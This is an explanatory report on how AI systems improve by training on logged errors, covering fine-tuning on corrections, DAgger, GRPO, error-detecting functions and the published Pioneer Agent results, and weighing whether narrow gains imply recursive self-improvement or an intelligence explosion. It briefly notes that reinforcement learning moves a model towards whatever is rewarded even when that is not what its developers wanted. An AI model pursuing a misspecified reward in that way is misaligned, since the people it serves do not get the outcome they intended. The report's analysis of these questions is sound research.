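# Learning from logged errors: how fast AI systems improve on narrow tasks, and what that says about general capability

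## The question and the ideas it needs

Developers can improve an AI system by recording its mistakes, correcting them and training the system on the corrections. The record, called an error log, lists the inputs on which the system failed, its outputs and, where known, the right answers. A correction loop is the repeated cycle of deploying a system, logging its errors, correcting them, retraining and redeploying. Much of this is routine engineering, but it attracts wider interest because some people see in it an early form of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, until humans can no longer keep up. In September 2026, Olson (2026) reported in the Axios article *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that some of the field's leading figures think the world is not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion".

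In a hypothetical example, a shop uses a program to send each customer message to the right team, such as refunds, deliveries or accounts. The program misroutes 15 in 100 messages. Staff log the misrouted messages, label each with the correct team, and add them to the program's training data. A week later, the program misroutes 2 in 100.

If the shop counted properly, an observer can presumably conclude something about this program. To conclude anything about AI in general, or about its future, the observer would need facts beyond the two error rates.

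### What training changes

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most models today learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, the neural network, as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights largely determine the output for a given input. The same report uses the term "AI system" for a finished product that combines one or more models with other software, such as a chat window or a content filter.

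Training changes the weights. Suppose the shop's model reads "my parcel never came and I want my money back", computes a score for each team, and picks deliveries when the right answer was refunds. The training procedure works out how much each weight contributed to the mistake and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have made the mistake smaller. In its simplest form the rule is

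new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

where L is a number that measures how wrong the output was, ∂L/∂w is how steeply L rises as that weight rises, and η is a small step size. The procedure repeats this over many examples. At no point does anyone write a rule about parcels.

The model uses the same weights for every message, so changing them to fix one message also changes the scores for messages that nobody logged. A correction can therefore improve or worsen how the model handles those other messages.

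A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed between rounds of training, so it can repeat a mistake a thousand times without learning from it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, points out that AI systems work from their training data and whatever the current task supplies, and do not build up skill over time as people and animals do. Some models, mostly in research, do update their weights during use, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, covers work on them. In the shop, though, the improvement came from a procedure around the model, in which somebody noticed the errors, supplied the answers and ran the training again.

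Developers train large models in stages. The first and most expensive is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from an immense and varied collection of text, images or other data. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and the shop might fine-tune one on its corrected messages. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers fix errors such as misrouted refunds by repeatedly fine-tuning the existing model.

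Fine-tuning on corrections requires someone to know the right answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a way to score the model's attempts. The score is called the reward, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. In the shop, the reward might be 1 if the team that receives a message keeps it and 0 if the team passes it on. The score can come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In both cases, someone has to decide what earns a reward, and training will move the model towards that even if it isn't what the shop wanted.

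### Testing on cases the model has not seen

The figure of 2 in 100 means little until one knows which messages the shop counted. If it tested the new version on the same messages it had used for training, a program that had only memorised the log would get a perfect score. A held-out test avoids this by using examples that the developers kept out of training. When test questions end up in the training data, the score rises without a matching gain in ability. Bengio and colleagues call this problem data contamination.

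Correction loops are especially exposed to this because they are designed to turn observed failures into training material. Once a failed test item is logged and used for training, it is no longer a valid test item. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) run such a loop on a customer-service model for a food-delivery business. They take training failures and evaluation cases from separate sources and never mix them.

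Even when the test messages are kept out of training, the measured improvement can be imprecise or have another cause. If the shop's held-out test has only 100 messages, two errors are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of about 0.2% to 7%, and fifteen errors with a rate of about 9% to 24%. Those ranges do not overlap, so the program very probably did get better, but a claim that it got "seven and a half times better" would be unreliable. The messages may also differ from week to week. If a postal strike filled the first week's inbox with unusual complaints, the error rate would have fallen the following week without retraining. A fair comparison runs the old and new versions on the same held-out messages.

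### One task and many

Sorting the shop's messages is a narrow task, meaning one well-defined job with its own inputs and measure of success. General capability is ability across many different tasks, including ones the system was not trained for. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results, from general-purpose AI, which performs a variety of tasks. Their glossary defines artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical system that matches or beats humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

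These two distinctions are easy to confuse because a general-purpose model can do a narrow task. If the shop's program is a small classifier that can only output the names of eight teams, it is meaningless to ask whether the week's training made it more capable in general, since it cannot do anything else. The question does make sense if the shop fine-tuned a large language model. That model could already translate, do arithmetic and write code, and the training may have left those abilities better, worse or unchanged. Researchers call it transfer when training on one task changes performance on another, and testing only on customer messages will not reveal it.

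How to measure general capability is a dispute of its own, and some philosophers doubt that there is a single quantity to measure.

### Singularity and intelligence explosion

The idea of runaway improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, it "could design even better machines", and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

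Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms people at everything, including machine design, and the intelligence explosion comes afterwards. The argument doesn't cover a program that gets very good at one thing.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the novelist Vernor Vinge with introducing the term "singularity" in 1983, though the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann that used the word in a related way. Chalmers separates three uses. In a loose sense, it means ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers adopts the core sense, which is an intelligence explosion through the mechanism Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In that sense, "singularity" and "intelligence explosion"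 both mean a runaway process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate.

A third term, "recursive self-improvement", causes more trouble because its definitions vary widely. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from more than two dozen publications between 1965 and 2026. It quotes Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who has distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system can design its own successor unaided, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories see a compounding speed-up in their productivity.

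Jiang and colleagues trace "recursive self-improvement" back to Good, but they apply the phrase to a customer-service loop that is much more limited than the machine he described. The model's own failures supply the training cases, and a copy of the model that has been told what went wrong acts as teacher. But a stronger outside model finds the failures, diagnoses them and writes the repairs, and a person approves each release. Jiang and colleagues classify the result as "bounded" self-improvement.

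Chen and colleagues centre their survey on that boundary. They define bounded self-refinement as improving a system against a fixed external standard, and open-ended recursive self-improvement as also changing the standard or the mechanism that makes the improvements. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a similar distinction in 2015. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve. The shop's loop is bounded and weak by these definitions, because its standard is fixed (did the message reach the right team?) and the retrained program is no better than the old one at correcting logs or designing training procedures.

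### Fast, broad and self-accelerating

An observer of the shop might claim that the system improved fast, that it improved broadly, or that its improvement made the next improvement faster. People easily confuse these claims in conversation, but each needs its own evidence.

Speed is the easiest to establish. Measuring it requires two error rates from a fair held-out test, the time between them, and ideally the amount of data and labour used. An error rate that falls from 15 to 2 in 100 in a week has halved nearly three times, which is fast if the test was sound.

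To measure breadth, the shop would have to test the model before and after training, using tasks that were not part of the training and that differ enough from it. Sorting another shop's messages is only slightly different, so success there would be little evidence of ability in chemistry or contract law.

Self-acceleration is the hardest to show, partly because it depends on what one measures. If the shop's error rate fell by the same factor again in a second week, from 2 to about 0.27 in 100, the weekly improvement would shrink from 13 percentage points to under 2. The number of halvings per week would stay the same, so neither measure would show acceleration. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the same point about growth. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals accelerates in absolute terms, because each step is bigger than the last, but its percentage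 growth rate is constant. Most models of an intelligence explosion make the stronger assumption that the time between doublings shrinks.

Chalmers quotes a short version of that stronger idea, written in 1996 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by its designers, who are themselves AI systems running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so on paper infinitely many doublings fit into four years. As Chalmers says, physical limits would stop the process well before that. The doublings speed up because of feedback, since the designers run on the computers they improve.

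Shrinking intervals alone would not prove such feedback. If the shop's third week went faster than its second because the manager had hired twice as many people to correct the log, the hiring caused the speed-up. Self-acceleration requires that the earlier improvement itself caused the later speed-up. This effect must also outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, and economists' growth models try to describe the balance between the two.

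Even real acceleration may not last. Thorstad's example is world population, which by some models grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated this growth to an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

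The three properties also need not occur together in AI systems that do AI research, where people most expect them to. Such systems might speed up their own development and still be narrow. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe found it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other tasks too. Others expected it to need costly new data and adaptation for each new field.

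## How a logged error becomes a correction

The shop's staff can run their correction loop by judgement when they have a few dozen errors a week, but developers with thousands need a procedure. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) argue that the training itself is less difficult than the decisions around it, such as which failures to fix and what data to collect. Their system automates most of those decisions for small deployed models, so it is a convenient guide to the steps.

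### From a failure to a tested repair

Someone first has to find out that the program failed. The easiest signal to collect is a user's reaction. If the deliveries team forwards a message to refunds, the program probably made a mistake. Reactions are unreliable, though, because a team may forward a message for other reasons, and many customers who get a poor answer simply leave. Human reviewers judge more carefully but can read only a sample. Some tasks allow an automatic check, such as running a compiler on code the model has written. For other tasks, developers often ask a second language model to act as judge. In the log that Atreja and colleagues use, the judge can be a scoring formula or a language model, and a human verdict overrides either. Each entry holds the input, the model's output, the verdict, the judge's reasons and a corrected output.

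The next step is to group the failures by cause. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) warns against listing expected errors before looking at the data. It recommends that a person read and annotate records and build the categories from them, while an AI agent checks earlier records for each new category. This advice comes from practice rather than an experiment, but there is evidence that the categories are useful. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) found that a given model tends to fail at a given task in a few repetitive ways. When Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, wrote TypeScript programs, three simple patterns covered about 75% of the programs that failed to compile.

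Atreja and colleagues separate failures that training can fix from those with an outside cause, such as a badly written prompt or an input that is ambiguous even to a person. If the shop merged two teams and nobody updated the program's list of names, retraining would be a slow way to correct the list. For each group of failures that training can fix, their system writes new inputs that should trigger the suspected weakness and runs the deployed model on them. If the model handles those inputs well, the logged failures may have been flukes.

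Then someone has to supply the right answer. For the shop this takes almost no work, since the right answer is the team that finally dealt with the message. A faulty solution to a maths problem needs rewriting. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside model to correct the wrong solution with as few changes as possible. The corrected version then differs from the original mainly at the mistake, so most of what the model being trained learns from it should concern the mistake.

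Training on the raw log without this step would strengthen the errors the shop wants to remove, because fine-tuning makes the outputs in the training data more probable and the log pairs each message with the wrong team. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test, in which researchers trained models before RL on worked solutions that used a variety of sensible approaches but ended in wrong answers. These models did worse on all six benchmarks than models that went straight to RL, and adding more varied approaches did not help.

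Training data can include a wrong answer as long as the training does not push the model towards producing it. For example, developers can let the model read a wrong step but calculate the weight changes only from the correction that follows.

Corrected failures make up about half of the training data that Atreja and colleagues assemble. Another 25–35% is hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble a failed case but have a different right answer. If the model has already been fine-tuned, 10–20% is replay, old training data mixed in to limit the loss of earlier abilities. The datasets are small, typically 100 to 200 examples for a classification task. They don't let any label appear more than three times as often as another, because the model could then do well by guessing the most common one.

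The system retrains from the original base model each time, not from the last repaired version. If a repair goes wrong, returning to the previous dataset restores the previous behaviour. Before release, a new version must by default score at least 96% on the logged failures and get no more than two cases wrong in a sample that the old version got right. The logged failures also supply the corrected training examples, so the 96% score does not come from a held-out test.

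### Corrected examples and hard negatives

Fine-tuning on corrected examples is the most direct way to use an error, but it can overcorrect. Suppose the shop's program keeps sending "my parcel never came and I want my money back" to deliveries. After training on fifty such messages with the label "refunds", it may send every message about a missing parcel to refunds.

Hard negatives are meant to prevent this. The shop could pair the message above with "my parcel never came, please send another", which belongs with deliveries. Both messages are about a missing parcel, but the customers want different things, and the program can get both right only by using that difference. Atreja and colleagues create one hard negative for each difficult case and report that these were essential.

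Even so, changing shared weights has side effects that may not show up in overall accuracy. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compares a model's individual answers before and after fine-tuning on correct solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, fine-tuning fixed 25 answers and broke 25 others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fixed 51 and broke 51. The model's accuracy stayed the same on both sets, although many of its answers changed.

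Liu and colleagues try to avoid such damage by changing less of the model. They search for a small set of internal units linked to the errors, and use questions the model already answers correctly to make sure that changing those units doesn't affect the correct answers. In mathematics, they trained about 1.4% of the units they considered. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 80% to 91%, and the model kept 99.4% of its average performance on eight other benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning came within 3 points of that GSM8K score, so most of the gain seems to come from the corrections rather than the choice of units.

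### Correcting a learner where its own mistakes lead

Misrouting one customer's message does not change what the next customer writes. In driving, however, a small steering error puts the car in a position that the human driver never got into, where a program that has only copied the driver has no example to follow. The program is then likely to make a second error, which takes the car further from the positions it has examples for.

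*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), an early form of the correction loop for such tasks. An expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on a record of what the expert did in each situation. The learner then performs the task, mistakes included, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on these records and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developers keep the version that does best in validation.

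The mathematics shows why the second round matters. Let the task have T steps, and let ε be the chance that the learner picks a wrong action in a situation the expert would meet. At each step there is a chance of about ε that the learner makes its first mistake, and after that as many as T steps may go wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore grow on the order of

T × εT = εT².

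For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this upper bound is 100, which is every step in the task. The true number is lower even in bad cases. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence item by item, receiving the correct previous item in training but its own previous output in use. With the same ε and T, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with 0.01 × 100 = 1 if no mistake led to another.

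DAgger aims for that last figure. Ross and colleagues prove that if the learner errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches by itself, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the bound for the example is 1 mistake. If the expert can get the car back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant. But if the wrong action drives the car off a bridge, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to εT².

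The comparison between 1 and 100 also assumes the same ε in both cases. The learner's own situations are more varied than the expert's, so a program that errs 1% of the time on the expert's route may well err more often on its own route. DAgger's guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, assuming each round supplies unlimited examples. With limited examples, the proof needs more rounds. The measure of error must also have a mathematical property, strong convexity, that neural networks generally lack, and an expert must be available to label whatever situations the learner reaches.

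In practice the method worked without all of this. Ross and colleagues tested it on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it beat earlier methods, and on handwriting recognition, where it was competitive with the best.

### Reinforcement learning from failed attempts

RL can train a model from scores alone, without an expert. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. GRPO weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average reward, so training makes above-average attempts more probable and below-average attempts less probable.

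Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Some versions, including the one Liu and colleagues use, also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Here that is about 0.43, so the weights become roughly +1.73 and −0.58.

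If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each score equals the average, so every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a task on which all eight attempts failed. Four ran out of space without running any code, one stopped after a single failed try at running some, and three settled on a faulty method. A teacher would have found plenty to correct in these attempts, but GRPO gave them all a weight of 0.

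This happens often when tasks are hard. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K, which is 43% for p = 0.1 and eight attempts. For sixteen attempts, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives 18.5% at p = 0.1 and 2.8% at p = 0.2. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups carried no signal at the worst point of training. Other measurements can look normal while this happens, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, advises developers to log the share of such groups from the first step.

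This kind of training gets no signal from the errors a model makes every time, which are presumably the ones its developers most want to fix.

A model can learn to solve a task it has never solved, because training on other tasks changes the same weights. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows this with puzzles in which a small model shortens a string of symbols by fixed rules. Before RL, the model solved none of the test puzzles at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it only on easier levels. It learned to combine several permitted steps into one, so longer solutions fit within its output limit. After this training, it reliably solved the hardest puzzles within sixteen attempts.

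Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, studied how maths problems go from unsolved to solved. In one set of runs on 1,024 problems, about 120 went from unsolved to solved, but about 116 went the other way, so much of the movement may have been churn. They also found that failed attempts at problems the model would soon solve had more uncertainty near the beginning, which might mean the model had not yet settled on one approach. They used this pattern to penalise attempts unequally within groups where every attempt failed, which restores a training signal. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 10 percentage points, or three problems.

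*Save Your Saturated Data* applies a similar remedy to tasks the model always solves. It adds failed attempts to the all-correct groups so that the successes can again be compared with failures. Across three training runs of a small model, this raised the average score from 29.4 with ordinary GRPO to 32.0.

### What wrong answers contribute

Penalizing wrong answers can help a model find right ones, even though a penalty only indicates what to avoid. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that discarded every successful attempt and trained Qwen3-4B on the failures alone. The model then solved 94.0% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after ordinary GRPO. Training on successes alone did not improve the model.

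Zhu and colleagues explain this by the fact that probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose a message belongs with refunds, but the shop's program gives deliveries a probability of 60%, refunds 30% and accounts 10%. A penalty on deliveries frees some probability, and most of it goes to refunds, because the training step raises the other options according to how probable they already are. This works only if the right answer is already a strong candidate, as it was for Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained the model with its "thinking" mode off, but with that mode on, it scored 94.5% before any training. The penalties brought out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation.

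That dependence probably explains why later tests disagreed. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that learning from failures alone worked in subjects where the model was already strong, but learning from successes alone did better on logic tasks where it was weak. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. The first improved when trained on only successes or only failures, though less than with both. The second got worse with either alone. The third, when trained only on failures, eventually produced garbled characters because the penalties kept moving probability from likely words to anything else.

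The puzzles that Abdulsalam and colleagues used show more closely what failures add to training, because a program can check every step of every attempt. They compared RL with fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. Fine-tuning was faster at first but then levelled off, and the fine-tuned model took many invalid shortcuts. An attempt can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, and fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole attempt, including that step.

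With the group-average weights, failures count against such a step. In the earlier example of eight attempts, if an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures, its total weight is 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.5, so training makes it rarer.

In the same way, successes keep training from discouraging correct steps. A correct step that appears in two successes and four failures has a total weight of 2 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = +0.5. With the failures alone, its weight would be −1, and training would discourage it. *TTPO* (2026) applies these weights only to failures, so it has this problem. To limit the damage, it penalises only the half of each failed attempt that a formula marks as most likely to contain the error. This evidence suggests that wrong answers are most useful when training also includes right answers to the same question.

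### Notes kept outside the weights

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and store the lesson as text or code that the system uses the next time it runs. If the shop's program is a language model, staff might add a line to its instructions: "If the customer asks for money back, choose refunds, even if the message is about a parcel." The line takes effect at once, and staff can read, edit or delete it. This also works with a rented model whose weights the shop cannot change. But the model has to process the line with every message and is not guaranteed to follow it.

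For agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, the notes can come from their own history. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists Reflexion (2023) and ReasoningBank (2026) among the systems that store an agent's past interactions to guide its later decisions.

Kim and colleagues turn a model's errors into small functions that detect errors of the same type. They collect 50 to 500 outputs from the model, and a compiler or similar checker separates the valid from the invalid and groups the invalid ones by type of error. A larger outside model then writes a function to recognise each type. For example, one function catches programs that try to change a value declared as constant. The researchers keep a function only if it rarely blocks valid output. When the model is in use, the system stops an output as soon as one of the functions flags it, and the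 model tries again.

With 132 of these functions, the compile rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B on TypeScript rose by over 60%, to about the level of an unaided model five times its size. A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so the gain is more in validity than in problem-solving. The method also depends on repetitive errors. For Gemma3-12B, the functions caught only 4% of the invalid TypeScript programs.

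The notes also don't transfer well from one model to another. In a specialised language for machine-learning code, the functions caught 69% of the errors made by the model they were written for and 24% of those made by other models. In a task where models had to summarise conversations without leaking names, the figures were 83% and 68%.

Notes can also be used to update the weights. For the eight failed attempts, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* gives a teacher model an account of what the failures exposed. The model in training then learns from that teacher, even though no attempt succeeded. Jiang and colleagues' food-delivery loop works on a similar principle, using a copy of the model that is told what went wrong.

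### Which errors teach

Waiting for a system to fail is slow, so robotics researchers often create errors deliberately. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving program that had learned only from correct driving. On a real road, the vehicle drifted until it straddled the lane line. The program's developers reduced the problem by shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the program to steer back.

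Wu and colleagues tried the same idea on three small language models, using four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They inserted between one and four errors into a fifth of the worked solutions. They followed each error with a one-sentence acknowledgment of the mistake and then the correct step. The models learned to produce the acknowledgment and the correction, but not the error.

The gains were small. Accuracy in multiplication rose by less than 5 points, and in Sudoku two of the three models gained about 10 points while the third gained nothing. The researchers found the reason by showing the models partial solutions that ended in an error. In Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the kind that models make themselves. In multiplication, the same model recognised 100% of the artificial errors and 78% of the models' own kind, but the share it went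 on to correct fell from 99% to 40%. Sometimes it pointed out a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

The artificial errors were realistic in form. For at least 95% of the models' own multiplication errors, the error generator produced the identical wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. But the two kinds of error occurred in different places. A random error is easy to spot because it occurs at a step the model would normally get right, whereas the model's own errors occur where it assigns the highest probability to the wrong step. This fits the argument for DAgger, that a learner needs correction in the situations its own mistakes produce. Wu and colleagues also think it helps explain why RL, which uses the model's own attempts, is better at producing self-correction. However, they did not train an RL version for comparison, and much larger models might behave differently.

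Manufactured errors are sometimes useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions, then paired them, as the rejected answers, with correct solutions. Training on plausible wrong solutions worked better than training on obviously flawed ones. The task was to prefer a right solution to a wrong one, which is easier to set up artificially than noticing one's own mistake halfway through a calculation.

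Another approach is to find out why a model fails and give it practice on that weakness. In the method of Wei and colleagues, one model writes maths questions and another, the solver, attempts each one many times. A separate model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer, finds the earliest point where the reasoning differs, and records the cause in general terms. The question-writer then targets the recorded causes in proportion to how many failures each has produced, and uses its remaining questions for free exploration.

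In one case, the solver had to find x from log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. The algebra gives two candidates, 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3, but both logarithms are defined only if x is greater than 5, which rules out the second. The solver checked this in one attempt but not in another, so the diagnostician recorded a failure to check conditions after algebraic steps. In a later practice question, the solver had to find the sum of the solutions of √(x + 6) = x. Before further training, it accepted both 3 and −2 and answered 1. Afterward, it put the candidates back into the equation, rejected −2 and answered 3.

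The model Qwen3-8B averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with this method, compared with 69.5% with free exploration alone and 70.1% with targeted questions alone. The diagnoses therefore helped most when combined with free exploration. Using a much larger diagnostician added only one more point.

The gains stopped after the fifth round, and by the seventh the average had fallen to 71.4%. One likely reason is that the loop has no answer key. Both the training and the diagnoses treat the solver's majority answer as correct, and the method marks a weakness as "mastered" once the solver answers the relevant questions consistently, even if its answers are wrong. When people checked the majority answers to 200 of the questions after the fifth round, a quarter were wrong.

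## How large and how fast the measured gains are

Some of the largest published gains from a correction loop come from Pioneer Agent, a repair system that Atreja and colleagues built at Fastino Labs. In April 2026 they reported using it to repair two small models, each running on inputs from a public benchmark. They ran the models and scored the results themselves, which is normal for this kind of work.

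### Two repaired models and a spam filter

The first model had a job much like the one in the shop, sorting requests into 30 categories such as translation, flight status or changing a user name. It sorted 2,546 of 2,999 logged requests correctly, or 84.9%. A few confusions accounted for many of the 453 failures. For example, the model put 39 of the 40 misread questions about flight status in the category for telling the time, apparently because they began with "how long". Pioneer Agent assembled 1,254 training examples from corrected failures and hard negatives, then retrained the model. A training run for this type of model takes 2 to 5 minutes. The whole process, including the diagnosis, took about an hour and cost $3.48.

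Atreja and colleagues summarise the result as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two percentages cover different sets of requests. The old model sorted 84.9% of all 2,999 requests correctly. The retrained model was right on 450 of the 453 requests that the old model had got wrong, or 99.3%. To check whether retraining had introduced new errors, the researchers also ran the retrained model on 198 requests that the old one had sorted correctly, and it got 197 of them right. If that rate holds for all 2,546 requests that the old model sorted correctly, the retrained model would sort about 99.5% of the logged requests correctly, so the mismatch doesn't exaggerate the improvement.

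A more serious problem is that the 453 failures, once corrected, also supplied training examples, so the 99.3% is not a held-out score. We don't know how many new messages would go to the wrong team, which is what a shop manager would need to know. It is probably well below 15 in 100, because new requests would share the patterns behind the failures, but this is a guess.

The second model marked the names of people, places and organisations in news text, a task called entity extraction. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because most words are not names. Researchers instead use precision, the share of the program's marks that are right, and recall, the share of the real names that it finds. A program that marks everything has perfect recall and terrible precision. The F1 score combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

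F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model's F1 was 0.345 before the repair and 0.810 after it. Before the repair, it had made 11,367 false marks and missed 1,890 names. If the score pools all the texts, its initial recall was about 0.65 and its precision about 0.23, so roughly three out of four marks were wrong.

In between, Pioneer Agent had retrained the model on many texts that contained no names, switched to a larger version of the model, and raised the confidence required for a mark from the usual 0.5 to 0.99. The stricter threshold would remove many false marks even without any training. Atreja and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning from errors.

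The spam filter is a cleaner case because the agent set aside a fifth of the data, about 1,116 text messages, before training. Training on the other 4,458 messages raised F1 from 0.159 to 0.983. The agent then looked at the remaining errors and added 55 examples in three batches, which raised F1 to 0.997.

Adding 55 examples, or 1.2% more data, removed most of the filter's remaining errors, but that was only about four messages. The filter made five errors on the test messages at 0.983 and must have made about one at 0.997. Nearly all of its improvement had come from the 4,458 ordinary examples. The agent also chose each added batch after studying errors on the test messages, so by the end those messages were no longer a fully held-out test.

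### Error data against ordinary data

None of these results show whether the gains came from the errors in particular or whether any extra training data would have done as well. Atreja and colleagues examined this with Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized language model, on a test of 572 school-level maths problems. They had altered somewhat more than half of the problems to imitate messy real-world inputs, for example by adding typos or irrelevant numbers.

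The logs used for training contained similar alterations, some of which ruined the problem. In one, "bought" became "didn't buy", but the recorded answer still assumed a purchase. For this comparison, the researchers gave every logged example a perfect correction, so any difference between the methods would come from the choice of examples and not from wrong labels.

| Training data | All 572 items | Altered items | Unaltered items |
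|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| All logs, 60% ruined | 64.3% | 56.0% | 75.2% |
| All logs, 40% ruined | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| Failures plus random ordinary examples | 68.5% | 58.6% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary examples only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| Error data curated by Pioneer Agent | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

Curated error data produced the highest score, but only 1 point above ordinary examples. That is about six items out of 572, which could easily be chance. Ordinary examples did slightly better on the altered items, where practice with messy inputs should have helped most. Curated error data did better on the unaltered items, by about nine items.

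Choosing which errors to train on made a much bigger difference. Training on all the logs gained 7.8 points over the untrained model, while training on Pioneer Agent's curated set gained 15.6. The gap is about 45 items, which is unlikely to be chance. Training on all the logs still helped when the corrections were perfect, but it made models worse in another of the team's experiments, where many corrections were missing or wrong.

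A much larger comparison used errors to decide which ordinary examples to train on. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe a language model from the chip-maker AMD. Near the end of its fine-tuning, they trained two versions from the same starting point, each on 512,000 examples from the same pool. They drew the examples for one version at random. For the other, they first gave the model questions with known answers. A second model described each failure and what training data might fix it, and a third turned those descriptions into queries to search the pool for suitable examples.

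The average score on eleven benchmarks was 72.85 with random selection and 74.37 with error-guided selection. Both versions trained on the same number of examples, so this is a fairer test of whether errors are useful, and they seem to have helped a little. The researchers used error-guided selection only for maths and code, but the biggest gain, 4.8 points, was on a test of following instructions. On two tests based on different years of the same mathematics competition, one score rose by 3.6 points and the other fell by 0.5. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the 1.5-point average gain may be luck.

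Training a model on examples it already gets right can also be useful. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the same model on different sets of 616 examples and tested it on 106 held-out problems that it had failed when given a small reasoning budget. After training on examples it could already solve, the model solved 40.6% of the test problems, substantially more than after training on random examples. It did best after training on examples where extra reasoning had helped it, but the test favoured this set because the researchers had picked the test problems for the same property.

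### Fast cycles in coding products

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs some of the fastest publicly described correction loops. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press a key to accept. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model by RL on whether people accept its suggestions.

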